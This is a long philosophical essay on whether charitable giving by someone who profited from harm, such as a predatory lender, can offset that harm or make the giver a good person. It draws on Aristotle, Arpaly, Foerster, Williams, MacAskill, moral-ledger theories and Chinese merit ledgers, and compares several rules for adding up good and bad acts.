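Aristotle would be harsher on the lender. He lists people who "lend small sums and at high rates" among those who take from wrong sources, right after pimps. He thinks "stingy" is too mild a word for people who take on a grand scale, such as tyrants who sack cities and plunder temples, and calls them "wicked." He also thinks a wasteful person can learn to give well and stop taking badly, but that stinginess, which for him includes greed for gain, is incurable. If Aristotle is wrong about that, the lender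 could become generous by closing his firm and giving carefully for years, and a single gift on the day he retires would be a start.

### Giving for the right reasons

For Aristotle, the worth of a gift depends on the giver's whole character. Recent philosophers mostly start with a single act and ask what earns a person credit for it. Arpaly compares two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because her accountant urged her to. The gifts are equally desirable, but the compassionate donor deserves more praise.

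Arpaly's explanation starts from Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. She argues that he deserves no moral credit because his reason for charging fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them right. This would be true even if the desire for profit always led to fair prices, so the problem is not that he would cheat whenever cheating was more profitable. She compares him to someone who picks up *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel. A donor who gives only for the tax deduction is in the same position, however reliably the deduction leads him to give.

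Arpaly holds that people deserve praise for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) defends nearly the same idea, which she calls the Coincident Reasons Thesis. On her version, you deserve praise for an act to the extent that the reasons that moved you match the reasons that morally justify it. Paying for the children's treatment is justified because they are sick and it will cure them, so a donor who gives for those reasons gets full credit.

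Markovits thinks her account poses a problem for utilitarians. For a strict utilitarian, a gift is right because nothing else the donor could have done would have produced more well-being. Hardly anyone gives for that reason. If donors deserve praise only when they act for the reason that makes the act right, then almost none of them deserve it, including one who gives because they can't bear to see a child suffer.

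Acting for the right reasons is different from wanting to do right. Arpaly imagines Ron, an extremist who believes that killing people is generally fine but that killing a fellow Jew is wrong. He would like to kill Tamara and refrains only because she is Jewish. He wants to do the right thing and does it, but he deserves no praise. Huckleberry Finn, by contrast, thinks that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing, but he helps anyway because he has come to see Jim as a person like himself. Arpaly puts Oskar Schindler in the same group because his moral common sense was better than his opinions. A businessman who scoffs at charity but can't leave a person in trouble may also be a better person than his opinions suggest.

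Her second condition is that a person deserves more praise the more deeply they care. Someone who keeps helping others through a severe depression cares more than someone who helps only when life is going well. The least impressive of the three is the person who gets a call from a charity on a Sunday morning, thinks "why not?" and gives because her credit card is within reach of the bed. All three act for good reasons, but it would take very little to stop the last one.

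Arpaly holds that a person's record matters only as evidence of how much they care. A teacher who hasn't missed a class in 26 years probably cares about his students, unless it turns out that he would have been just as punctual running a fireworks factory that employed children. Someone can also come to care deeply in a few months. Arpaly describes an indifferent teacher who starts to care after reading a novel about a school. If his new concern is deep, his work deserves as much praise as the veteran's, though his colleagues may reasonably wait to see whether it lasts.

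If the lender has changed like this, his gift deserves full praise, but his thirty years of lending still count against him. He might point out that he never wanted any borrower to lose a car. For the same wrong, Arpaly blames someone who acts out of indifference less than someone who acts because he wants others to suffer. But she thinks that a profound indifference, the kind that lets someone kill for profit, is much worse than a taste for small cruelties. The lender foresaw the harm but didn't intend it, which may help show that his lending was permissible, as it does for MacAskill's wheat trader. It does less to show that he is a decent man, because he foresaw the harm for thirty years and kept lending.

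### Can a gift cancel the blame?

Wrongness offsetting would make the bad act permissible. Foerster also considers blameworthiness offsetting, in which the act stays wrong but a person who does both the bad act and the good one ends up morally no worse than if they had done neither. This is closer to what people mean when they ask whether giving can make someone good.

There is a simple argument that a good act must be able to make up for a bad one. Bad acts generally make you a worse person and good acts generally make you a better one, so some good act should improve you at least as much as a given bad act worsens you. If you do both, you should end up at least as good a person as you were before.

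Foerster thinks this argument is invalid. It shows that some pairs of acts balance out, but offsetting requires doing the good act *in order to* make up for the bad one, and that motive may take away the credit for the good act. Suppose Jeff's meat eating earns him 10 units of blame, and a $200 donation made for the animals' sake would earn him 10 units of praise. If he donates only to offset his own blame, his reason for donating has nothing to do with what makes donating good. By Markovits's standard, he then earns no praise and still has 10 units of blame.

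But Foerster defends blameworthiness offsetting, for two reasons. The first is that "to offset what I did" can describe two motives. Jeff may want to avoid becoming a worse person, which Foerster calls an inward-looking motive. Or he may want to avoid leaving the world worse than it would have been, which is outward-looking. Someone with the outward-looking motive presumably cares about the animals or people affected, since otherwise it is hard to see why the state of the world would bother him. So his reasons overlap with the reasons that make the gift good, and he earns some praise.

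I would expect a person with the outward-looking motive to behave differently from Jeff, though.

 

Jeff donates exactly enough to offset the harm he causes by eating meat. If he cared mainly about animals, it would be odd to stop there, and odder not to try eating less meat. A donor who stops at that point is probably thinking about his own moral record.

Foerster's second reason is that people rarely act from one motive. Jeff may give mostly to clear his record and partly because he minds that animals suffer. He then earns only partial praise, which for a $200 donation may not outweigh the blame for eating meat. But Foerster thinks giving a kidney to a stranger is so exceptionally good that even 5% of the full praise for it would be a lot, presumably more than that blame.

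Put as a rough formula, a gift cancels the blame if

$$m \times P \geq B$$

where $B$ is the blame for the wrong, $P$ is the praise the gift would earn from pure motives, and $m$ is the share of the giver's motives that match what makes the gift good. If $B$ is 10 and $m$ is 5%, $P$ has to be at least 200. Foerster doesn't use numbers like these, and it is a separate question whether praise and blame come in amounts that anyone can add. But they bring out his conclusion, which is that the worse the motive, the more impressive the gift has to be.

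The kidney example weighs a large gift against a fairly small wrong, so it gives little reason to think a donation could offset thirty years of ruining people. Foerster also mentions a possible restriction that would count against many rich donors: only supererogatory acts, those that go beyond duty, can offset anything. Jeff can't make up for eating meat by refraining from murder, because he has to refrain from murder anyway. If very rich people have a duty to give away a large part of their money, only what they give beyond that could count. Likewise, the $20 million that the lender owes his borrowers could not count. Still, Foerster allows for partial offsetting, so a gift could leave the lender a better man than if he had only lent, but worse than if he had never lent or given.

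### A donor who wants a good name and one who wants to save lives

Ray and Nadia ran identical loan companies for thirty years, and each has given $90 million to the same children's charity. Ray gave because the charity will put his name on a hospital. Nadia gave because she read about a childhood disease and couldn't stop thinking about the children who had it.

Ray's motives don't overlap at all with what makes the gift good, so $m$ is zero and he gets no credit however much he gives. He resembles Aristotle's vulgar rich man, who puts on a club dinner as lavish as a wedding banquet because he thinks people admire him for it. The charity should still want Ray's money. But if Ray cared about the children even slightly, the kidney argument would apply to him, because paying for thousands of treatments is exceptionally good too.

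Nadia deserves full praise for her gift, but it is puzzling that children she had never met distressed her so much when, for thirty years, the borrowers whose letters arrived at her office did not. Arpaly thinks that people who care about something tend to notice it, as a bird lover notices a bird on the roof. If Nadia now cares about people in trouble, she should start to notice her borrowers. If she never thinks of them, her concern for the children may be real but narrow, or a passing mood. Arpaly's extreme example is the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, whose diaries record attacks of compassion for the regime's victims that he overcame with relative ease. She thinks he would have deserved negligible praise even if he had once acted on one and let a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany.

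By Foerster's definition, Nadia isn't offsetting, because she didn't give to make up for anything. A donor whose motive falls between hers and Ray's would want to become a good person rather than look like one. Arpaly is suspicious of this motive in cases like that of Flaubert's Madame Bovary, who sews clothes for the poor after an affair ends badly and loses interest when the next lover appears. Bovary is in love with the romance of being good. But a donor can also feel, without any romance, that he has done wrong and ought to do better. In her later paper, Arpaly acknowledges that some philosophers think a concern to do the right thing is enough to earn credit. If they are right, Foerster's inward-looking donor may deserve more credit than Foerster allows, at least when he wants to do right and not just to feel better.

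### George the chemist

Character also bears on whether to take a harmful job. Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to work to support them, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The chemist says that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who will push the research along faster.

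A utilitarian will say that George should obviously take the job. Williams thinks this leaves out the idea that people are responsible for their own acts in a way they aren't for anyone else's.

Williams thinks a utilitarian who merely weighs George's distress against the benefits of the job misunderstands it. George doesn't regard his distress as an unpleasant feeling that more money might compensate for, because it expresses his belief that the work is wrong. People build their lives around some commitments, and George's opposition to these weapons may be one of them. Williams argues that asking George to set it aside because of what another chemist would do attacks his integrity, since it treats him only as a means of getting the best available result from other people's plans. Williams concludes that taking the job would be wrong for George, though he thinks that Jim, who can save 19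 captives by shooting one, probably should shoot.

According to Marshall (2025), the objection is that moral theories ignore the reasons people have because of their commitments, not that morality demands too much. MacAskill reads it similarly, and asks whether integrity can make a harmful career ethically worse than a harmless one for someone who plans to donate.

MacAskill grants that Williams is right about George, but he thinks most people who consider earning to give are in a different position. Many have no deep commitment against working in oil or finance. Young people often haven't formed deep commitments, and choose a career partly to work out what their commitments should be. Someone who couldn't stand working for an oil company might be fine in management consulting.

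MacAskill argues that other people's commitments rest on a mistake. A climate campaigner may feel hostile to oil companies because people who work for them usually harm the environment. But her underlying concern is the environment, so if she could protect it best by working for an oil company and donating her pay, integrity would require her to revise her hostility. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by working at a capitalist firm than he would have shown by refusing.

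The campaigner's case depends on what she is committed to. If it is lower emissions, by whatever means, MacAskill is right. But many commitments are about one's own conduct. Someone committed to not cheating people isn't confused if she refuses to cheat one person to stop two others from being cheated. George could reason as MacAskill suggests, since taking the job would slow the research. If Williams is right that he should still refuse, George must be committed partly to having no hand in the research. Engels seems to have had no such commitment about capitalism. He wanted to overthrow it, and his salary helped him work toward that.

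MacAskill is right that a person with no commitments against selling ruinous loans loses no integrity by selling them, but his lack of reluctance is hardly to his credit. Cholbi, in *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, gives a reason to take more care when one's commitments are unsettled. He compares choosing a career to choosing whom to marry, because both choices help determine who we become. A 22-year-old who joins a predatory lender in order to donate is therefore deciding what kind of person to be for the next thirty years, as well as where to get money. Cholbi thinks she should do her fair share, though she needn't choose whatever does the most good, and that she shouldn't take work that cheats people or does them significant harm.

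Integrity alone doesn't make a person good, since a fanatic can have plenty of it. Williams's argument gives George a reason to refuse the job, but we can't use it to judge whether a person's commitments are worth having.

### What the gift costs the giver

Aristotle thinks generosity depends on the giver's resources, so a person who gives less can be more generous if he has less to give. He reports that people consider heirs more generous than those who made their money, partly because heirs have never known want.

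A gift can be measured against the giver's means in several ways, which can give different results. Suppose a cleaner who earns $25,000 a year gives $500, or 2% of her income. The lender gave a far larger share, 90% of his fortune, but he still has $10 million, while she may have gone without a winter coat. Buffett made the same point about himself when he wrote that his family would give up nothing it needed or wanted.

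None of this matters to the people who benefit. At GiveWell's estimate for mosquito nets, $5,500 saves about one child, whether the cleaner takes eleven years to give it or the lender gives it without noticing. Sacrifice doesn't change how much good a donor does, except that it may limit how much people are willing to give.

The giver's sacrifice is more relevant to character, and Arpaly's account suggests why. People who care deeply about something will act on that concern even when they have to give something up. The cleaner's gift shows that she cared enough to give up a coat. The lender's gift shows only that he cared enough to give up money he would never have spent. He may care as much as she does, or more, but a gift that requires so little sacrifice is only weak evidence of that. It is still some evidence, since most rich people could give away 90% of their money just as painlessly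 and don't.

Foerster's example may be so persuasive partly because donating a kidney, unlike most gifts, is about as great a sacrifice for a billionaire as for a cleaner. If Jeff had been a billionaire and had paid for a stranger's transplant instead, it would be much less obvious that he had made up for anything.

Aristotle doesn't judge giving by sacrifice alone. He also describes magnificence, the virtue of spending large sums well on things like public festivals and warships. He says a poor person can't have it and would be foolish to try. This seems unfair if virtues make someone good, because part of being good would then require wealth. It makes more sense as a point about skill. Giving away $90 million takes judgment that giving away $500 doesn't, and doing it well is an achievement even if the donor doesn't feel the loss.

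### Hidden motives, mixed motives and cold donors

One objection is that we can't see other people's motives. Arpaly agrees that conduct is a poor guide to them. A corrupt lawyer may return your book sooner than an activist who devotes her life to global justice, and a professor who won't chat in the hallway may only be worried about tenure. People can also be wrong about themselves, as Huckleberry Finn was, so a donor's own account doesn't settle what the motive was.

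This shows that we should be slow to call donors good or bad, especially ones we know only from the news, but not that motives are irrelevant. Courts face the same difficulty when they decide whether a killing was deliberate, and they still take intent into account. We also often have some evidence of motive, such as whether the lender gave anonymously, whether he stopped lending before or after the bad publicity, and what he did when a borrower wrote to him.

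Mixed motives are a smaller problem, since both Markovits and Arpaly allow praise to come in degrees, but their accounts can give different answers. Suppose one donor cares a great deal about sick children and also badly wants applause, while another cares about them slightly and has no other motive. The second donor deserves more credit if credit depends on the share of her motives that are good, but the first deserves more if it depends on how much she cares, as Arpaly thinks. Arpaly's answer seems right. It would be strange if a donor could improve her character by caring less about applause, even though she cared no more about children and ended up giving almost nothing.

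Consequentialists worry most about how this view ranks people. It implies that a kind man who sits with sick neighbors and gives $20 when he can is a better person than Ray, who has paid for thousands of children's treatments to get his name on a building. Yet the world would lose far more if Ray had never lived.

Arpaly can accept this, because she separates how desirable an act is from how much credit it earns. Ray's gift is far more desirable, and anyone who could bring about only one of the two should choose it. We have reason to want things that deserve no credit, such as rain in a drought. The drawback of this answer is that whether someone is a good person becomes a poor guide to whether we should encourage them, and someone choosing a career for the sake of others would do better to ask what her choices will achieve.

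The ranking is also less lopsided than it looks, because a person with a cold manner can still care about others. Arpaly points out that a thirsty person may feel a stronger desire for a soda than for her friends' well-being, and still care more about her friends. Similarly, a reserved donor who spends her evenings comparing malaria charities may care about children more than most people who cry at the appeal. Conversely, a warm-hearted man who gives every year to a charity that wastes the money, and never checks how it is spent, probably cares less about the people it is meant to help than he thinks.

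## Can good and bad acts be added up in a ledger?

To say that the lender's gift more than makes up for his loans is to treat his life as a ledger, with the children who recovered in one column and the borrowers who lost their cars and jobs in the other. On this view, the difference shows how good he is. People who judge by net effect need some such sum. People who think he still owes his borrowers reject it, and people who judge by character doubt that it could measure what they care about.

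### Credits and debits

Philosophers of responsibility often describe the record of a person's good and bad acts as a ledger. Jonathan Glover called ordinary blame a kind of moral accounting in 1970, and Michael Zimmerman developed the idea in 1988. In Zimmerman's version, as Cuypers explains in *The Strawsonian and Ledger Conception of Moral Responsibility* (2019), to praise someone is to judge that there is a "credit" in his "ledger of life," and to blame him is to judge that there is a "debit."

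Zimmerman uses the ledger as a metaphor for facts about what a person has done, which hold whether or not anyone notices them. Madoff, for example, was already blameworthy in 2000, when his clients still trusted him. An act counts as a debit only if the person knew it was wrong and had control over it. So a ruinous loan by Clayton Homes is a debit for Buffett only if he knew how its dealers behaved and could have stopped them.

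On the better-known rival view, from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, a person is responsible for an act if it is appropriate to respond to him with attitudes such as resentment. Cuypers tests the two views on a case in which the last human alive after a nuclear war tortures the last kitten for fun. A ledger theorist will say he is as blameworthy as anyone else who did this. A Strawsonian can answer that blame makes no sense when nobody is left to do the blaming. Cuypers doesn't settle the dispute.

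Neither view implies that the entries add up to anything. To illustrate the ledger, Cuypers gives an imaginary person six marks on a scale from −10 to +10:

| Act | Mark |
|---|---|
| A lie | −3 |
| Saving a life | +9 |
| A murder | −10 |
| A self-sacrifice | +5 |
| A treason | −7 |
| A donation | +1 |

Zimmerman doesn't add up the values. Their total is −5, and without the treason it would be +2, which would give a murderer a positive total. He says only that a person's moral worth "is a function of these events," and a function need not be a sum.

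Cuypers also suggests that the ledger may be a secular version of a religious idea, and quotes the *Dies Irae*, a thirteenth-century chant about a book that records everything and will be opened at the Last Judgment. Zimmerman takes no position on God. But some people have kept moral accounts because they believed gods were keeping them too.

### Ledgers that people really kept

According to the FYSK Daoist Culture Centre's *Ledger of Merits and Demerits*, the oldest surviving Chinese ledger of this kind dates from 1171, and at first Daoist priests used such ledgers to examine themselves. Every evening, the keeper compared his conduct that day with a list that gave each kind of deed a number of points. He wrote down only the points, not the deeds. He totaled the points each month and year and carried the balance forward.

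A ledger from the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) might assign five demerits for urging someone to go to court and three merits for bearing slander without complaint, according to Reed College's *The Records of Life and Death*. Bearing slander twice would then more than offset urging one person to go to court.

The ledgers became suddenly and widely popular in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, according to the publisher's summary of Brokaw's *The Ledgers of Merit and Demerit* (1991). Compilers produced special versions for officials, women and children. In *Lord Wenchang's Ledger of merit*, the blogger edwardwhite translates a modern ledger that fits on a sheet of A4 paper.

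The points were supposed to bring rewards. *Accumulating Virtue to Become Immortal* (Chen and Hu, 2026) studies a related tract that was in circulation by 1118. According to the tract, 1,300 good deeds would make someone a heavenly immortal and 300 an earthly one. A serious offense would shorten a person's life by twelve years, and a minor one by a hundred days. Spirits inside the body and in the kitchen were said to report regularly to heaven. The Daoist Ge Hong, who wrote about the same penalties some eight centuries earlier, admitted that he couldn't tell whether they were real.

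Yuan Huang (1533–1606), a scholar and official also known as Liaofan, helped make the ledgers popular with an account of his own life, available in a popular English version as *Liao Fan's Four Lessons*. A fortune-teller had predicted that Yuan would have no son and would die at 53. A Zen master taught him to keep a ledger and told him that bad deeds would cancel out good ones. Yuan vowed to do 3,000 good deeds, which took him more than ten years. Hoping for a son, he vowed another 3,000 and finished them in four years with his wife's help. She couldn't write, so she dipped a goose feather in ink and drew a red circle on the calendar for each good deed.

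After the son was born, Yuan vowed to do 10,000 good deeds in order to pass the highest imperial examination. He passed and became a magistrate. His wife worried that he had few chances to do good in a government residence, but a heavenly being told him in a dream that he had already fulfilled the vow. He had cut the local farmers' rice tax by nearly half, and that one act counted as 10,000 deeds. Yuan was 69 when he told the story.

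A system that rewards good deeds might attract selfish people. According to Sjøstedt (2015), in *Cultivating Confucian Virtues Through Buddhist Meditation*, Yuan taught that a good deed brings little or no merit if the person does it with the reward in mind. This is hard to reconcile with vowing 10,000 good deeds in order to pass an exam. Sjøstedt argues that Yuan recommended meditation partly for this reason, since it was meant to clear the mind of selfish aims.

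In one of Yuan's stories, an immortal offers to teach his student to turn steel into gold to help the poor. The student asks whether the gold will ever change back, and learns that it will after 500 years. He refuses to learn the trick because it would harm whoever owned the gold by then. The immortal tells him that this one thought counts as the 3,000 good deeds he needs to become immortal.

### Six ways to combine the entries

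A ledger's total depends on the rule for combining its entries. Suppose a lender named Martin has harmed ten borrowers by 10 units each, so the total harm $H$ is 100. His gifts have helped thirty sick children by 5 units each, so the total good $G$ done by the gifts is 150.

**Plain sum.** The balance is

$$G - H$$

Martin's balance is 150 − 100 = +50. This is the rule that someone who judges only by net effect would use.

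**Weighted sum.** Many people think that harming someone is worse than failing to help someone by the same amount. We can multiply harms by a factor $k$ to reflect this:

$$G - kH$$

If $k$ is 2, Martin's balance is 150 − 200 = −50. He breaks even when $k$ is 1.5. Foerster mentions the idea that the reasons for the good act may have to be two or three times as strong as the reasons against the bad one. 80,000 Hours gives a rough figure of 100 to 1 for violating someone's rights, which amounts to setting $k$ at 100.

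**Average.** If $n$ is the number of acts, the balance is

$$\frac{G - H}{n}$$

If we count each loan and each gift as a separate act, Martin has done 40 things and his average is +1.25. If we count all his lending as one act and all his giving as another, his average is +25. On the first count, bringing one of the children a toy worth 1 unit lowers his average from 1.25 to about 1.24, although he has done one more kind thing. The average also always has the same sign as the sum, so anyone with a positive sum still has a positive average.

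**Separate accounts.** Each person affected gets an account. For person $j$, the balance is

$$B_j = G_j - H_j$$

and the donor passes only if no account is below zero. Martin's accounts with the thirty children stand at +5 each, but his accounts with the ten borrowers stand at −10 each, so he fails. If he had spent 100 of his 150 units on repaying the borrowers and 50 on the children, he would have passed at no extra cost. The restitution view fits this rule best. Foerster describes a looser version, on which the good act must have a similar subject to the bad one, so that a gift to an animal charity might offset eating meat but a gift to a malaria charity couldn't.

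Some wrongs may be so serious that no good act can make up for them. Under a **threshold rule**, a person fails if any single harm he causes reaches a threshold $T$, whatever else he has done. Otherwise the plain sum applies. If $T$ is 50, Martin keeps his +50, because no borrower lost more than 10. If one borrower had lost the whole 100, Martin would have failed.

**Credit only beyond duty.** If $D$ is the amount that a person must give anyway, only the rest of his giving counts:

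$$\max(0,\ G - D) - H$$

If Martin's duty is 60, his balance is 90 − 100 = −10. If it is 40, his balance is +10.

| Rule | Martin's result |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | +50 |
| Weighted sum, $k = 2$ | −50 |
| Average over 40 acts | +1.25 |
| Separate accounts | Fails, with ten borrowers each owed 10 |
| Threshold, $T = 50$ | +50, or fails if one person bore all the harm |
| Credit only beyond duty, $D = 60$ | −10 |

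So two people can agree on every fact about Martin, and even on how bad the harm was and how good the gifts were, and still disagree about whether he is in credit. To settle that, they need an argument for one of the rules, because arithmetic alone can't show which rule is right.

### Madoff and Buffett under the six rules

Madoff does badly under all six rules. Even on a generous estimate, his gifts came to 1% or 2% of the principal his clients lost, so the sums and the average are far below zero. His accounts with his clients were in debit when the fraud collapsed, and although they have since recovered much of their principal, other people paid it. A fraud that ruined whole families would probably cross any threshold. And since the money he gave was largely his clients', giving it away could hardly count as going beyond his duty. Because he does badly under every rule, his case can't help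 us choose among them.

Buffett's case is more useful. The plain sum puts him far in credit, even if every allegation against Clayton Homes is true. By the *Forbes* count he had given $72 billion, about 129 times what Clayton earned before tax in 2014, and Berkshire has owned Clayton for 23 years. If Clayton had earned that much every year, and every dollar counted as harm, $k$ would have to be more than 5 to put him in debit. That is a rough guide, since a family that loses its home may lose much more than the lender gains. But his gifts to global health probably did far more good per dollar than the same money would have done in Omaha.

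The result changes if we keep a separate account for each person. If Dorothy Mansfield's description of her loan is accurate, and if Buffett is responsible for it, then he owes her, and the lives saved by the Gates Foundation do not reduce that debt. He could probably settle such debts at little cost. A threshold would count against him only if it were low enough to include loans like hers.

If credit starts only where duty ends, Buffett's credit depends on how much he has a duty to give. He has given away $72 billion and still has about $159 billion. If he must give a tenth of everything he has had, or about $23 billion, he has about $49 billion of credit so far. But if rich people have a duty to give away whatever they would never miss, almost all of his giving was duty by his own account, and a single debit from Clayton would leave him below zero after one of the largest gifts in history.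 Readers will disagree about whether this is a criticism of Buffett or of the rule.

### What the entries measure

So far the units have stood for how much people gained or lost. They could instead stand for the effort an act took, the sacrifice it involved, or the intention behind it, and these measures can rank the same acts differently. The cleaner's $500, for example, was probably a bigger sacrifice than the lender's $90 million.

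If a moral ledger counted only the effects of acts, a person's goodness would depend on things he couldn't have known. Counting only effort would give someone who finds kindness easy less credit than someone who has to force himself. Foerster defines the "moral efficiency" of an act as the strength of the moral reason for it divided by the effort it takes. We would generally want people to look for efficient ways of doing good, but a ledger of effort would reward inefficient ones.

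If only intentions count, the harm and the good a person causes don't affect the ledger. Khoury's doctoral dissertation (2011) defends a similar view, that what a person is responsible for depends entirely on his state of mind when he acts. Many of the Chinese ledger-keepers also thought that gods judge the heart. In a story Liao Fan tells, an official named Wei visits the spirit world and finds a courtyard full of records of his bad deeds, most of which were only thoughts, such as improper ones about a pretty woman. The record of his good deeds is a single scroll as thin as a chopstick, but it weighs more.

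The scroll held a proposal Wei had sent to the emperor, advising against a stone bridge because building it would burden tens of thousands of laborers. The emperor built the bridge anyway. The judge said that Wei's concern for so many people was a great good in itself, and that it would have been greater if the emperor had listened. So the judge counted both intentions and effects, but didn't explain how he converted one into the other. A donor like Martin is harder to record in a ledger, because his debits come from what he did to his borrowers and his credits come from how much he cared about the children.

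The best reply from defenders of the ledger is that its entries measure only how much praise or blame a person deserves. Effects, effort, sacrifice and intention all help determine the size of an entry, so we don't have to weigh sincerity directly against dollars. We often compare wrongs by seriousness, and judges use such comparisons to set prison sentences.

The comparisons needn't be precise, either. If Martin's harm is between 80 and 120 units and his gifts are between 130 and 170, the plain sum is between +10 and +90, so he is in credit. But if $k$, how much more harm should count than help, could also be anything from 1 to 3, his balance is between −230 and +90. Uncertainty about $k$ therefore matters far more here than uncertainty about the size of the harm and the help. This is a problem for the ledger view, because we can't find $k$ by researching loans and hospitals.

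### Credit for doing one's duty

A ledger that gave credit for everything we ought to do would have implausible results. Most of us have strong reasons not to murder our neighbors. If each day we refrained earned credit in proportion to the strength of those reasons, almost anyone could commit a burglary and still have a positive balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that minor wrongs may reasonably earn blame, while minimally decent behavior often doesn't seem to be enough for praise.

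The natural fix is to set zero at the point where a person has done his duty. Doing more earns credit, and doing less earns a debit. This differs slightly from the formula above, which gives no debit to a donor whose duty is 60 and who gives nothing. If we drop the "max" from that formula, he has a debit of 60, which seems fairer.

Some people do deserve credit for doing only their duty. Suppose a cashier who is about to lose her apartment finds $900 in a wallet that a customer left behind. She is obliged to return it, but she deserves more praise for doing so than a rich customer who isn't tempted to keep it. Someone who defends the ledger can reply that credit depends on how hard the duty was as well as on how far the person went beyond it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't earn most rich donors much credit, since a duty to give would have been easy for someone like Buffett to fulfill.

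### Saving up credit for a later wrong

The most serious objection to the ledger is that people could save up moral credit and spend it on wrongdoing. Suppose a surgeon who has saved 300 lives decides to kill her brother-in-law. If each life counts for one unit, she will still be 299 ahead. Yet hardly anyone thinks that saving those lives even partly entitles her to kill him.

Weighting harms more heavily doesn't remove the problem. If $k$ is 100, she could still commit three murders and offset them. A threshold rule would forbid this, since murder is beyond any sensible threshold, but the same problem comes up with lesser wrongs. For example, giving $1 million to a hospital doesn't earn a man the right to hit a waiter.

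A defender of the ledger can reply that it is a way to judge people after the fact, not a source of permission, and that an act's wrongness doesn't depend on what the person did before it. The ledger then covers only what Foerster calls blameworthiness offsetting, in which the act stays wrong. Zimmerman's metaphor also fits this reply, because nobody enters the credits for a purpose or can exchange them for anything. Even Yuan's credits brought only good fortune. A bad deed used some of them up, but having them never made the deed acceptable.

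She can add that relying on credit from past good acts makes a new bad act worse. The man who thinks "I've paid for this" as he hits the waiter is treating the waiter as something he can buy. If he gave to the hospital partly so that he could behave as he liked, that gift also deserves less credit than it seemed to.

This answers most of the objection, but a doubt remains about donors who gave sincerely. If the surgeon saved those 300 people because she cared about them, and only later came to hate her brother-in-law, her credits are genuine. Someone who simply adds up the ledger must then say that she is still a very good person after the murder. People might well say that she had been a good doctor, but they probably wouldn't call her a very good person now.

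We do seem to let people earn moral credit, but only with the person they helped. If a friend sat with you through a long illness, you will probably forgive her for missing your birthday, and you may think you owe her some slack. But she can't use that credit to excuse being rude to your sister, still less to a stranger. So the everyday experience that makes moral credit seem plausible is better evidence for a separate account with each person than for a single total.

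### Whether the rich can buy goodness

If moral credit depends on effects, people can buy it. At GiveWell's estimate of about $5,500 per life saved, someone who had caused one death could offset it for $5,500 if one life saved made up for one death. If $k$, the number of lives that must be saved to offset a death, were 100, it would cost $550,000. That is a trivial amount for a billionaire, but a cleaner who earns $25,000 a year would need her entire income for 22 years. Raising $k$ therefore makes it more expensive to offset a wrong without making the opportunity to do so any fairer.

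Power has the same effect. Yuan's wife sometimes drew more than ten red circles in a day. At ten a day, 10,000 good deeds would have taken her nearly three years, while Yuan reached that total by cutting a tax rate. He found this strange and asked a Zen master about it. The master answered that a sincere deed can be worth 10,000 others, and that the tax cut had in any case helped more than 10,000 people.

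Liao Fan has another story, about a woman so poor that she could give a temple only two cents. The abbot himself led the prayers for her. Years later, as an emperor's concubine, she returned with thousands of pieces of silver, and the abbot sent a monk to lead the prayers instead. He explained that her gift was larger but less sincere. Yuan counts the two cents as "whole" goodness and the silver as "half." He also admits that rich and powerful people can earn merit more easily, and says it would be a shame if they didn't use the chance.

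Someone who wants the ledger to count effects can reply more boldly that the rich really can do more good, and that it is no problem if the ledger shows this. But it would be unfair to mark a poor person down for having less to give, so the ledger could record how much good a person did with the opportunities she had. If the cleaner and the lender each did half the good they could, they would get equal credit.

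This seems to be the best version of the reply, but the same adjustment has to apply to harm. A cleaner can't ruin 10,000 borrowers, because nobody would lend her the capital. If we judge her credits by what she could have done, we should judge her debits the same way, and a petty cheat who took every chance to cheat might then be as bad as Madoff. Some people will accept that, but Madoff's victims would find it hard to agree that the size of his fraud has no bearing on how bad he was.

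### Whether the order matters

Adding up good and bad acts ignores their order, but order seems to matter when we judge a life. A lender who stops at 60, regrets his loans and spends his remaining years giving could do the same 100 units of harm and 150 units of good as a generous man who turns to predatory lending at 60. Every rule above treats them alike, but most people would rather be the first man, and would think better of him at 80.

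In the tract that Chen and Hu study, too, someone who had done bad things but repented and kept doing good would in time "obtain good fortune."

The ledger-holder could give later acts more weight:

$$\sum_t w_t v_t$$

where $v_t$ is the value of what the person did at time $t$ and $w_t$ is larger for later times. Suppose that acts before 60 count half. The reformed lender's balance is then 150 − 50 = +100, and the generous man who went bad has 75 − 100 = −25. But this rule has an absurd consequence. A man could ruin people until the last week of his life, give everything away from his hospital bed, and come out ahead of someone who gave the same amount at 30 and did a little harm afterwards.

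A better reply is that the order matters when we judge a person's present character, whereas the ledger covers his whole life. We think better of the reformed lender at 80 because his late gifts are evidence of his character now in a way that his early loans no longer are. If Khoury is right that responsibility depends on a person's state of mind at the time of the act, the gifts add new entries to the ledger but can't change the entry for the loans.

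The order of the acts also matters because someone can apologize only after doing wrong. If the lender repays a borrower because he regrets what he did, the payment is part of an apology. The same sum given to her ten years before the loan would have been a present. A defender of the ledger can count the regret as a further credit, but that credit depends on both acts together, so a ledger that scores each act separately can't include it.

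### Doing without a balance

Each of these replies keeps the ledger but complicates it by adding something, such as a weight, a threshold, a correction for opportunity or a line for repentance. Somebody may reasonably conclude that there was never a total to find. On this view, it can be true that the lender wronged his borrowers, that he did a great deal of good for sick children, and that he cared about the children but for thirty years didn't care about his borrowers. There is no further fact about whether he is in credit overall.

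This is compatible with much of the ledger view. All of Zimmerman's entries can be listed without being added up, as in Cuypers's list. A total leaves out much of what we want to know about a person. The Chinese ledger-keeper recorded his points but not his deeds, so he couldn't tell from his book whether a year-end balance of 50 came from many small kindnesses or from one rescue and one betrayal.

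The Strawsonian view gives a further reason to reject a single moral total, because attitudes such as resentment are responses to how someone has treated people. If the borrowers resent the lender and the children's parents are grateful to him, both may be right. The hospital gives the borrowers no reason to resent him less, and the loans give a mother whose child recovered no reason to be less grateful. Subtracting the resentment from the gratitude therefore doesn't give the proper attitude for anyone to have toward him.

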